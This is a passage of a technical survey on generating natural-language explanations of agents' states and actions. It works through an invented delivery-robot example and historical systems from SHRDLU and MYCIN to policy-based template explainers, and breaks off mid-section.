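# Turning an Agent's States and Actions into Natural-Language Explanations

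## What an agent has to explain and how sentences are made from data

The natural-language explanation of agents is a branch of artificial intelligence that puts a machine's situation and choices into sentences people can read. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates other software. Such a system holds its situation as variables, numbers or network activity, and an explanation has to turn these into a sentence such as "I went round because the door was shut". Research on planning and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, describes what there is to explain. Research on natural language generation, the study of programs that write, provides methods for putting it into words. Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025)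 dates that field's first doctoral theses outside machine translation to the 1970s, including one on summaries of tic-tac-toe games.

### A robot turns back

Take an invented delivery robot that carries a parcel along corridor B to room 214, at two metres every ten seconds. It meets a cart, measures the gap beside it, turns back and goes round by corridor C. The robot needs a gap of 0.6 m. Its log looks like this:

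| Time | Place | Clear distance ahead | Gap beside obstacle | Battery | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:00 | corridor B | 8.0 m | – | 34% | forward | −1 |
| 10:42:10 | corridor B | 6.0 m | – | 34% | forward | −1 |
| 10:42:20 | corridor B | 30.0 m | – | 34% | forward | −1 |
| 10:42:30 | corridor B | 2.0 m | 0.3 m | 34% | turn back | −1 |
| seven more steps | corridor C | … | – | … | forward | −1 each |
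| 10:43:50 | outside room 214 | 5.0 m | – | 33% | forward | +19 |

The state is the set of values that describe the agent's situation at one moment: place, distances, battery. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, separates the state of the world from the agent's observation of it, which may be partial. (This robot has no way of knowing who left the cart there.) The action is what the agent does in that state, and the policy is the rule, computed or learned, by which it picks one. The reward is a number that scores each step. Here every step costs 1 and delivery pays 20, so the last step nets 19. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return is the sum of its rewards, 8 for this trip. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

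return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum.

At 10:42:30 the robot could turn back or wait. It could not know how long the cart would block the way, so it had to compare expected returns, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Turning back and going round takes nine steps, for a return of 20 − 9 = 11. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody moves the cart at once. The robot then delivers in four steps, for a return of 20 − 4 = 16. Otherwise it loses ten steps waiting and still has to go round, for a return of 20 − 19 = 1. The expected return from waiting is 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.5, which is less than 11, so the robot turned back.

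*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form. The environment consists of states S, actions A, a function T for the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function R and a discount γ. In each state, the best policy picks the action with the highest expected return. A learning agent starts without T or R, and when there are too many states to list, a neural network usually estimates the returns. For this robot, a network might also output 11 and 5.5, but nobody could read the 30% chance or the ten lost steps from those numbers.

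### What a listener may ask

People put different questions to the same log, and the answers draw on different data.

*What did it do?* The trajectory is enough: the robot turned back at 10:42:30 and delivered the parcel by corridor C.

*Why did it turn back?* Now the answer has to include whatever moved the policy to that action, which was a 0.3 m gap.

The question "Why didn't it wait?" calls for a contrastive explanation, which compares the action taken (the fact) with the alternative the listener has in mind (the foil). The log has no row for waiting, so the 5.5 has to come from the policy. One method that Milani and colleagues describe uses remembered episodes to produce such explanations, for example that the chosen action has an 85% chance of success and the alternative has a 38% chance.

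The question "What if the gap had been wider?" calls for a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise. To find one, we run the agent's policy on a state that did not occur. For example, the robot would have driven on if the gap had been 0.7 m wide. Predicting what would have happened after that also requires a model of the corridor and the people in it.

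An explanation can fail because it answers the wrong question. Anselma, Di Lascio and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings of NL4XAI*, collected 142 chats in which customers of an Italian telephone company asked its automated assistant to explain something. One customer doubted a bill and got a list of the items on it. The customer replied asking only why the bill was not the promised 29 euros, and the assistant offered to change the subject. The list answered a "what" question reasonably well, but the customer had asked a "why not" question.

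### From the log to a sentence

*Building applied natural language generation systems* (Reiter and Dale, 1997) divides text generation into six tasks, which became the classic pipeline. For raw measurements, Reiter's textbook adds two earlier stages, one to find patterns in the numbers and one to turn the patterns into facts worth stating. Suppose someone asks why the robot turned back. From the robot's log, these two stages would produce BLOCKED (corridor B, object 17), TURN-BACK (robot), DELIVER (robot, parcel, corridor C) and BATTERY (34% to 33%), plus a link marking BLOCKED as the cause of TURN-BACK. The six tasks then run as follows.

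| Step | What it settles | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Content selection | which facts to mention | BLOCKED, TURN-BACK, DELIVER; battery and clock times drop out |
| Ordering | sequence and links | TURN-BACK, because BLOCKED; then DELIVER |
| Merging | which facts share a sentence | [TURN-BACK because BLOCKED] [then DELIVER] |
| Word choice | a word for each concept | "turn back", "because", "block"; "then", "deliver" |
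| Reference | a name for each thing | "the robot", later "it"; "a cart"; "corridor B"; "the parcel"; "corridor C" |
| Surface realisation | grammar and punctuation | "The robot turned back because a cart was blocking corridor B. It then delivered the parcel by corridor C." |

Reiter's *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (1994) found that systems with very different theoretical bases had settled on this kind of one-way pipeline, in which later modules give no feedback to earlier ones. A mistake in an early module therefore carries through to the final text, where it is expressed in good English.

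Such a mistake can first happen when the data is cleaned. The log has a reading of 30 m between readings of 6 m and 2 m, evidently a sensor fault. In Reiter's driving-feedback example, a car is above the speed limit for five seconds except for a single reading, and the system treats that reading as noise and reports one stretch of speeding. This is right for a report about the world, but it can be wrong for a report about an agent, because the agent's policy received the faulty reading too. If the robot had sped up at 10:42:20, the fault would have been the explanation.

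When selecting content, the most important facts are not always enough to make sense of what happened. Babytalk, a family of programs that Reiter worked on, summarises the records of babies in intensive care, and its first version kept only the most important events. It reported that an oxygen reading had suddenly decreased to 8.1 and then that it had suddenly decreased to 9.3. Users complained. The reading had risen in between, but slowly, so the program had ranked the rise as unimportant and left it out. Anselma and colleagues, building on earlier work by Biran and McKeown, give each fact two scores, one for its general importance and one for its effect in the case at hand. A narrow gap seldom affects the delivery robot's decisions, but in this case it determined the robot's choice. A fact like this, with low importance and high effect, gets the role of exceptional evidence. This approach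 seems to suit explaining agents, since people mostly ask about unusual cases.

Merging two sentences can imply a causal link that neither sentence implies on its own. "The nurse gave the baby morphine and the baby vomited" suggests that the morphine caused the vomiting. Babytalk merged sentences sparingly for this reason. Similarly, "The battery fell to 33% and the robot turned back" would suggest that the robot turned back because of the battery level.

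Words also mean different things to different people. In a project on weather forecasts, Reiter's group counted how five forecasters used "by evening". One meant 18:00 in 30 cases and another meant midnight in 80, so the group's program avoided the phrase. "Blocked" may similarly mislead a listener who pictures a corridor closed from wall to wall. How an explanation should refer to something also depends on what the listener already knows. Staff will understand "corridor B", but a visitor may need "the corridor past the library".

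Surface realisation is the most predictable step. It handles tense, plurals, agreement and full stops, and free software libraries do it well.

### A template, a grammar and a neural network

Three kinds of program can produce the sentence "The robot turned back because a cart was blocking corridor B."

The simplest method uses a template, a fixed sentence with slots that the program fills from data: "The robot turned back because [object] was blocking [place]." *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation* (van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, 2005) defines template systems as those that turn data directly into the wording of a sentence, with no representation in between. Its example, "[train] is leaving [town] now", is usable only when the departure time is close to the moment of speaking, so a template needs a condition as well as slots. For the robot, the condition might be that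 the action is "turn back" and the gap is under 0.6 m. Someone has to write every template and condition beforehand.

Templates can produce ungrammatical sentences, such as "two carts was blocking", but errors in their conditions are worse. If a dispatcher recalls the robot just as it reaches the cart, the condition still holds and the template still gives the cart as the reason. Even short templates are easy to get wrong. In the preprint of Reiter's textbook, a seven-branch template for basketball results compares team B's score with itself, so a win by team B of 5 to 19 points is described as "edged", the verb meant for wins of less than 5.

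A grammar-based generator first builds a structure without word endings: subject *robot*, verb *turn back*, tense *past*, and a reason clause with subject *cart*, verb *block* and object *corridor B*. Grammar rules then turn this structure into a sentence. If the number of carts changes to two, the rules change "was" to "were" without a new template. However, the developer needs a lexicon, a grammar and the earlier modules that build the structure, which is a good deal of work. The rules also don't check facts, so a wrong fact still produces a grammatical sentence. Reiter, in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, thought templates simpler and less work where a system needs only a few types of sentence. A robot with a dozen actions may well need only a few. Van Deemter and colleagues point to template systems that add agreement rules, and argue that there is no crisp distinction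 between template and grammar-based systems.

A neural generator maps the log, or the selected facts, to text in one step. *Neural Methods for Data-to-text Generation* (Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes how such networks learn content selection and surface realisation together from pairs of data and text. The networks need many pairs, and a standard collection of restaurant descriptions has 50,602. Fine-tuning, which adapts a network already trained on general text, needs fewer, though Reiter reports that Facebook's engineers still had people write 25,000 responses to train a weather assistant. A prompted language model needs only an instruction and perhaps five or ten examples.

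The typical fault is hallucination, a statement that the supplied data do not support, such as "because a nurse had left a cart in corridor B". A network can learn to hallucinate by imitating training texts that include details missing from the data they are paired with. Sharma and colleagues report that only 60% of the content in RotoWire, a collection of basketball reports paired with statistics, traces back to the statistics.

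Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had nine open-weight models turn small sets of facts into sentences in four languages, 11,388 times each. Another language model, whose verdicts they had checked against human ones, judged the results and found unsupported information in under 1% of the outputs of the two largest models and in 4 to 13% for the three smallest. They also tested whether models override data that conflicts with their stored knowledge, a fault that would matter a great deal for agents. One model, given the false date 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, wrote the true date, 1620. But across all models, false inputs lowered the score by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. This suggests that a model, at least a large one, would probably describe a robot's log full of odd behaviour mostly accurately.

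*Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025) describes the old trade-off, in which rules give accurate but stiff text and neural networks give fluent but unreliable text. The figures above suggest that this trade-off has weakened. Having language models write the rules can also avoid it. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), language models wrote rule-based generators in ordinary Python, averaging 168 lines, which then ran without any model. Six specialists checked 100 texts from each of three systems. They found no hallucinations in the written program's output, but found major ones in 5% of texts from a prompted 2024 language model and 40% of texts from an older, fine-tuned network. The program left out facts as often as the prompted model did (6%), and some of the generated programs crashed on unfamiliar date formats. Still, two software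 engineers could find the line of code behind a given word in about ten seconds.

Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2020) observe in *The Natural Language Pipeline, Neural Text Generation and Explainability* that end-to-end neural networks that write text from data are often black boxes. They look to the older pipeline approach for a way to break these networks into separate parts. If a neural network also chooses the robot's actions, the system that acts and the system that explains the actions are both opaque.

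### Plausible and false

An explanation can be plausible and consistent with the log but still give the wrong cause. Suppose a visitor asks why a robot turned back and hears, "The robot turned back because its battery was running down." The log shows the battery falling from 34% to 33%, but the robot's policy ignores the battery until it drops below 15%, so the robot would have turned back at the same spot with a full charge.

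The sentence has high plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. It lacks faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the action. By contrast, "The robot turned back because 11 is more than 5.5" is faithful but has low plausibility, since it would satisfy almost no one.

Researchers who study text generation, including Kochelka and colleagues, use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a text and the data supplied. The battery sentence is faithful in that sense but not in the sense used here, since it gives the wrong cause. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses a language model to mark each error in a text as an incorrect fact, a fact that the data cannot confirm, a misleading statement or something else. A checker of this kind would find the falling battery in the log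 and pass the sentence, because the log has no column for causes. Scores that count the words a text shares with a human-written one would also miss the error, since the battery sentence and the cart sentence are nearly the same length and begin with the same five words.

Milani and colleagues warn against after-the-fact explanations that are "plausible but not valid", which may increase people's trust in an agent without any basis in how it decides. For example, a building manager who believes the battery story will order a new battery and leave the cart in corridor B.

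Anyone can look up the invented robot's 15% threshold and reject the sentence, but a neural network policy has no explicit rule to look up. Somebody has to run the agent again with a full battery and see whether it still turns back, an idea behind many later tests of faithfulness. Without such a test, the listener can judge the sentence only by how plausible it sounds.

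## Explanations read from rules, plans and goals, 1970s to 2000s

The first programs that explained their own actions worked from goals and rules that people had written as symbols with English names. To explain an action, these programs found the right entry in their records and used it to fill in a template.

### Climbing the goal tree

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks on a simulated table in response to typed English. It broke each command into goals and subgoals and kept parts of the resulting tree in memory. In the sample dialogue, it built a stack with a red cube on top. To put the cube there, it first had to clear the cube, which meant getting rid of a green pyramid standing on it, so it picked the pyramid up.

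The user asks why the program picked up the pyramid, and then keeps asking why. The answers are, in order, to get rid of it, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green cube, to stack up the three blocks, and finally "because you asked me to". For each answer, the program finds the event the user asked about, looks up the goal that called for it and describes that goal. If there is no higher goal, the event must have been a command, and the program prints the fixed last phrase.

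The program uses the same tree to answer other questions. For "how", it goes down a level and lists the subgoals, and for "when", it names the main goal in progress at the time. If the user asks how it did a step at the bottom of the tree, it can only reply that it can't analyse how. If the user asks why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it replies that it can't explain a non-existent event.

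SHRDLU built its sentences from small templates. The template for putting something down had four parts: a form of "put", the first object, "on" and the second object. The verb became "to put" after a "why" question and "by putting" after a "how" question. Referring to objects took more work. In Winograd's example of a "how" answer without pronouns, "a large red block" appears three times, and a reader can't tell whether that means one block or three. SHRDLU therefore had rules for when to write "it" and "that cube".

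These answers are faithful almost by construction, because the goals they mention are the goals that directed the hand. The record had a small gap, because SHRDLU recorded every block it put down but recorded a pick-up only when the user had ordered one. It inferred the other pick-ups from where objects had ended up.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, acted mostly by asking questions, and a doctor could challenge any of them. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN answered these challenges. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. To reach a goal, such as the identity of an organism, MYCIN tried the rules that could conclude something about it. If it could not yet settle a rule's condition, it made that condition a new goal and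 tried more rules or asked the doctor. It recorded these steps in a history tree, including which rules it had tried for each goal, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed.

In one consultation, MYCIN asks as its fifteenth question whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN first gives its interpretation of the doctor's question, then replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. It adds that if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. This explanation restates Rule 037, separating the conditions already met from the one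 still open.

If the doctor asks WHY again, the system explains the next higher goal: the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to find the organism's identity. The doctor can also move down the tree by entering HOW and the number of a fact. For the fact about oxygen, the system shows Rule 027, which concluded it. For the staining result, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

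The system generated its English explanations from the rules themselves. Scott and colleagues built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and wrote a template for each function. For example, the clause `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` prints as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". A new rule built from existing functions therefore needed no new text. The subject was so narrow that the system could interpret the doctor's typed questions with a dictionary of only about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns.

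MYCIN could also answer "why not" questions about conclusions its rules covered. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have led to that conclusion and found one, Rule 033. It then reported that the rule required a round organism and that it had already established that this one was not round. This contrastive explanation was easy to produce because the rules for the foil were in the same file as the rules for the fact.

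### The reason behind a rule

A doctor can read Rule 037 and still wonder why it matters where the patient caught the infection. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argues that programs such as SHRDLU and MYCIN can describe what they did but cannot justify it. An expert system can perform well without any record of why its rules are sound, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the reasons and used them to write the rules, but left them out of the program because it runs correctly without them.

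Swartout's test case was an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its useful one. The old version of this program reduced the dose when it found certain warning signs. When it prompted for the level of calcium in the blood and the user typed "why?", it displayed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Like SHRDLU's answers, this one listed the goals above the current step, but it didn't explain why calcium mattered. Another fault was that the program's longer explanations included its bookkeeping, describing additions to and removals from internal lists in the same tone as the medical steps.

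In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the old program and ask questions aloud. Some questions were about the method, such as how the program calculated a target. Others asked for a justification, such as why it called for a temporary reduction. The rest came from confusion about the program's own questions. Translating the code into English answers only the questions about method.

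XPLAIN dealt with justifications as well, by having a second program write the adviser and keep its notes. The writing program worked from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes: too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to a fatal arrhythmia, and so do high calcium and low potassium. The domain principles held general methods. One of them, slightly simplified, reads:

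- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Rationale: look for any finding that causes a dangerous change which an increased level of the drug also causes.
- Method: if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it.

The writing program matched the rationale against the causal facts and found two matches, high calcium and low potassium. It wrote a dose check for each and stored the match that produced it. When the new adviser asked about potassium and the user typed "why?", the adviser retrieved the stored match and explained that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart liable to the same dangerous change, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the next question was about calcium, the adviser gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium. Labels on the steps hid the bookkeeping from doctors, though a programmer could still ask to see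 it.

These answers are faithful to how the adviser was built, a slight change from the earlier explanations. When the finished adviser runs, it checks the potassium level and cuts the dose without using the causal chain. The justification describes how that check came to exist, which is probably more useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust the advice.

Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake in the old adviser, which had treated an underactive thyroid as one more condition that makes the heart sensitive to digitalis. The condition did not fit the principle, and when Swartout went back to the medical literature, he found that it instead slows the removal of the drug by the kidneys. The approach also required someone to supply the causal model and the principles, and to build a program that could write programs. Swartout at first thought this too hard and planned to record the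 reasons by hand, but he came to think that a representation good enough to explain a program is most of what is needed to write it.

### Replaying a decision with details changed

XPLAIN's approach suited a field with textbook knowledge and settled methods. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, which explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. The pilot had to perceive, plan and react under time pressure, and the right way to represent strategy in its field was still a research question. Debrief did not read the pilot's rules, but put the pilot back in the remembered situation and experimented.

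Take the pilot's decision to start using its weapons against an enemy aircraft. Debrief works as follows.

1. It recalls the state at the moment of the decision. During the mission it has stored the changes in the state at each decision, which takes several hundred memory entries. A full trace would have had to hold over 6,000 rule firings.
2. It cuts the pilot's decision process off from the flight simulator and runs it on the recalled state, to confirm that it makes the same choice again.
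3. It removes one feature of the state and runs the process again. If the pilot now chooses something else, the feature mattered, and Debrief keeps the other choice as an alternative that the pilot might have taken.
4. It repeats this for the other features, and for the parts of any feature that turns out to matter.

Debrief needed seven such reruns to explain the weapons decision, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find which facts about it did. For example, it mattered that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile and had chosen a path of approach, and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief stated the facts in a sentence beginning "I started using my weapons because" and added that under slightly different circumstances the pilot would have flown towards the aircraft to close the distance. The user could then select one of the stated beliefs and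 ask about that too. Debrief also learned a rule from each rerun that linked the situation to the choice, so similar decisions later needed fewer reruns or none.

The delivery robot's story about its battery needed this kind of test, since reruns would remove the battery from the explanation and keep the narrow gap.

Johnson notes that Debrief may miss a decision the pilot made because something was absent, unless the state marks the absence explicitly, for example with the value "unknown". Removing features one at a time should also fail when two reasons are each sufficient. If a cart blocks the robot's way just as a dispatcher recalls the robot, deleting either fact doesn't change the robot's action, so neither would appear to be a cause.

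Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development. They found the explanations very helpful for checking whether the simulated pilot behaved properly. They kept asking about the beliefs Debrief mentioned, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. The generated English was the weakest part of the system, but the pilots didn't much mind. The sessions showed that specialists wanted such a tool, but they were too informal to show much about how accurately it described the simulated pilot's decisions.

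### Simulators for training soldiers

Ten years later, a computer game used the same idea. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, which trained US Army captains to lead about 120 simulated soldiers through fighting in a town. The captain gives orders to platoons, and the program splits each order into smaller tasks for squads and teams, such as "clear building" into "secure building perimeter" and "assault building". The captain may not see how a single soldier's task follows from the original order, and may blame the program for a failed mission.

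The game logged every shot, new unit and change of task, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission. In the review afterwards, the captain could pause the replay, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon: its mission, the mission's status, how the platoon was divided up, how many soldiers it had and its ammunition. The system answered using templates, with sentences such as "2nd platoon has 25 soldiers". It did not rerun missions with details changed.

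Users cannot ask for a reason, in Swartout's sense, with any of the five questions. The system could not explain to a captain why the platoon had to secure the perimeter before the assault, because the task specified only the order of the steps. Van Lent and colleagues considered writing a motive into every task but judged this unwieldy, since somebody would have to do it again whenever a task was added or changed. They preferred a planner that would derive the tasks from first principles and could retrace that derivation, which is close to what XPLAIN had done.

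Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the answers, which were evidently faithful to the simulation, revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. In a 2003 evaluation by the Army Research Institute, 60% of the soldiers thought that the game had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanations, so their contribution is unknown.

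The successor project tried to build an explainer that would work with any simulator. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give an example of what can go missing. A team about to clear a room always throws a grenade before going in. If the simulator stores this as a fixed procedure, nothing in it states what the grenade is for. How much work an explainer needs therefore depends on how the simulator represents behaviour:

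| Form of the simulator's behaviour | How the reasons reach the explainer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with stated goals, preconditions and effects | The explainer imports them automatically | The simulator's developers must already have stated them |
| If-then rules | A person marks which conditions are real preconditions and which are bookkeeping or reasons to abort; a program then imports the rules | The marks can go out of date, though they sit beside the rules |
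| Ordinary program code | An expert writes a separate description by hand | Every change in behaviour has to be made twice |

Core and colleagues encountered two of these cases in a single character. Their simulated doctor runs a clinic in a dangerous district, and a trainee captain has to persuade him to move it. The doctor's physical actions had stated preconditions (treating patients requires supplies, for example), which the team imported with little trouble, though the import revealed some bugs. Hundreds of rules governed his reasoning about the conversation. The team covered only the rules about trust and linked each by hand to an English phrase, such as "the negotiation failed because you lost the trust of the doctor". They also had to specify 110 questions, each with a matching database query.

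Swartout had warned about this kind of prewritten text twenty years earlier. If a programmer changes a rule but forgets to update the phrase attached to it, the program will give a fluent but wrong explanation of what it did.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Another line of work started from the way people explain each other's actions. We say that Anna took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, or because she wanted to stay dry. A belief-desire-intention agent makes decisions in similar terms, using beliefs about its situation, desires (goals it would like to achieve) and intentions (goals and plans it has committed to). The project description *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* suggests that, since people explain actions this way, such an agent might be able to explain its own actions by the beliefs and goals it used to choose them.

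The remaining problem is content selection, because even a simple action has too many beliefs and goals behind it to list them all. Suppose the delivery robot were such an agent. Asked why it turned back, it could give the goal just above the action ("I wanted to go round by corridor C"), a higher goal ("I wanted to deliver the parcel") or the belief that triggered the change of plan ("I believed that a cart was blocking corridor B"). All three accurately describe its decision, but giving them all, along with every other belief the plan relied on, would overwhelm the listener. A rule for choosing can be as simple as "always give the goal one level up" or "always give the belief that triggered the action".

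Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, compared four such rules by asking 20 people which explanations they found most useful. In *Do You Get It?* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues had 30 people rate how natural and useful the explanations from three rules were. The best kind of explanation depended on the action, so an agent that always gives its goal, or always its belief, will sometimes give the less helpful one. In the robot example, the wish to deliver the parcel explains the whole trip, but the robot would have had the same wish if it had driven straight on, so its belief about the cart is more informative about the turn.

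Both studies were small and measured which explanations people preferred. All the candidate explanations came from the agent's actual reasoning, so choosing the one people liked could not produce a false explanation. That safeguard no longer applies when explanations come from somewhere other than the decision process.

### Why explanation was cheap

These systems could produce explanations easily because their decision processes were already symbolic. SHRDLU's goals, MYCIN's rules and a belief-desire-intention agent's beliefs all had names that a template could print, and each program used the same entries to act and to explain. Debrief did not use the pilot's rules, but it still relied on a state with a feature for "hostile" that it could delete. People had to spend months writing the rules beforehand, and more work was needed wherever they had left something out, as with the grenade and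 the perimeter. A policy computed from probabilities and rewards may still have named variables in its states, but it has no goal tree or rules from which to produce an explanation.

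## Templates filled from computed policies, 2008 to 2023

MYCIN could answer WHY by printing the rule it was using. A computed policy has only numbers, such as the delivery robot's expected returns of 11 and 5.5, and printing the calculation would not help much. Khan, Poupart and Black point out in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that it would show only standard probability theory and the principle of choosing the highest expected return, which nobody needs to check. People do need to check the input, which consists of the rewards and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for a task specified this way.) An explanation should pick out the parts of the input that led to the action.

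An early approach was to have experts write the reasons. Elizalde and colleagues did this in a training assistant for operators, which Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) describe in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. When a trainee made a mistake, the assistant showed the best action, a justification worded for a novice, intermediate or advanced user, and a diagram that highlighted the most relevant variable. The program automatically selected the variable that made the largest positive difference to the expected return, but the justifications came from a knowledge base that somebody had to fill from manuals or interviews. Dodson and colleagues later built an English-language interface for academic advising that drew general explanations from the computed policy, and used past cases and a hand-made vocabulary for details specific to universities.

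### The fewest terms that settle a choice

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, removed the need for written justifications. Their method rests on another way of calculating a policy's value. Instead of following the agent step by step, it counts how often the agent can expect to be in each state. This count, the occupancy frequency λ, discounts later visits by γ, just as the return discounts later rewards. For each state s′ it satisfies

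λ(s′) = start(s′) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s)

where start(s′) is 1 for the state the agent is in now and 0 for the others, π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, and the sum runs over all states s. The value of the policy is then each frequency times its reward, added up:

V = Σ λ(s) r(s)

Many states earn the same reward, so the method groups them and needs only one term for each reward value.

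Suppose the delivery robot works all day with γ = 0.9. It earns 10 for a step in which it hands over a parcel, 1 for a step in which it moves while carrying a parcel, and 0 for any other step. It meets a cart and can turn back or wait. The frequencies are as follows.

| Kind of step | Reward | Frequency if it turns back | Term | Frequency if it waits | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over a parcel | 10 | 3 | 30 | 2.5 | 25 |
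| Moves with a parcel | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Anything else | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 34 | 10 | 28 |

Both sets of frequencies add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − 0.9). Khan and colleagues suggest reading the discount as a chance of stopping. If the robot had a 10% chance of stopping after every step, it would take ten steps on average, three of them handovers.

Turning back is worth 34 and waiting 28, and the explanation should show this with as few terms as possible. The method gives a set of terms E the value

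V(E) = Σ λᵢ rᵢ (terms in E) + Σ λⱼ r_min (terms left out)

where r_min is the lowest possible reward. In other words, it assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. An explanation is sufficient if V(E) is still higher than the value of the next best action, and minimal if no smaller set of terms would do. To find one, the program ranks the terms by how much each adds when included, λ(r − r_min), and takes them from the top until the total beats the rival. Here the gains are 30, 4 and 0. The first term alone gives 30 + 4 × 0 + 3 × 0 = 30, which is more than 28, so the program stops. If waiting had been worth 31, it would have needed the second term as well.

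The worst-case assumption matters once rewards can be negative. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, turning back is worth 24 and waiting 18. The handovers alone now contribute 27, more than the whole policy is worth. Counting the other seven steps at −1 brings the total down to 20, still more than 18, so the explanation stays the same. Khan and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling the rewards never changes the explanation, so if the explanation changes, a designer knows that the task itself has changed.

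The program then puts each chosen term into one of three templates. The first is for an action that leads to the situation far more (or less) often than any other, by default at least twice as often as the next one. The second is for an action with the highest or lowest frequency but a smaller margin, and the third gives the frequency without a comparison. For the robot, 3 is more than 2.5 but not twice as much, so the program uses the second template: "TurnBack is likely to take you to ParcelHandedOver = Yes about 3 times, which is as high as any other action."

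This sentence is faithful to the calculation, but it doesn't prove to the reader that the action is best, because the template omits the reward of 10 and the alternative's total of 28. An action can bring the most handovers and still be the worse choice if it also leads to a large penalty. The method rules this out, but the reader can't verify that from the sentence.

Khan and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. The first was recommending pairs of elective courses to students, using probabilities estimated from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. This task had 117.4 million states but only four possible terms, and its explanations needed one term in 134 cases and two in 48. They grew longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best, as one would hope, since a close decision takes more explaining. The second task was deciding when to prompt a person with dementia who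 was washing their hands, and the explanations were for the carer. It had 19 possible terms, and explanations for 382 randomly chosen situations needed between two and six. Once the program had the policy and the second-best action, it took between one and four seconds to produce each explanation on a laptop of the time.

The wording was stiff, as in one explanation that two courses were likely to lead to "CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final about 0.86 times". Thirty-seven computer science students each read three of the program's explanations and two written by human advisers. In 59% of cases they said they understood the program's explanation without further information, and in 71% that it contained something that helped them decide. Students at first disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine. When asked what was most convincing,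 57% chose both kinds of explanation together, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the program's alone.

Some students asked for the frequencies of other actions, and many asked why the recommended pair was better than the pair they preferred. Khan and colleagues therefore extended the program to fill the same templates for the student's choice, which makes the output a contrastive explanation. Other students objected that the program ignored their interests and career plans. Better wording could not have fixed this because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the method takes the rewards and probabilities as given and cannot justify them. Swartout's medical students had met a similar limit when they asked the old digitalis adviser for reasons it did not contain.

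### Describing when an action occurs

Khan's method needs a full model of the task, with readable names for its variables. Many robots run on ordinary program code or a learned network and have no such model. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) worked from the controller's observed behaviour instead. A programmer supplies predicates, which are yes/no tests on the state such as "the corridor is blocked", and gives each one a phrase to use in sentences. Answering a question then takes five steps.

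1. Match the question to a stored pattern. "When do you turn back?" fits "When do you [action]?" Other patterns ask what the robot does in a given situation, or why it did not do something.
2. Collect the recorded states in which the controller picks that action.
3. Run every predicate on each of those states, so that each state becomes a row of yeses and noes.
4. Look for the shortest logical formula that covers these rows and none of the others.
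5. Replace the symbols in the formula with their phrases and print the result.

Take the delivery robot with three predicates. Its log shows the following behaviour.

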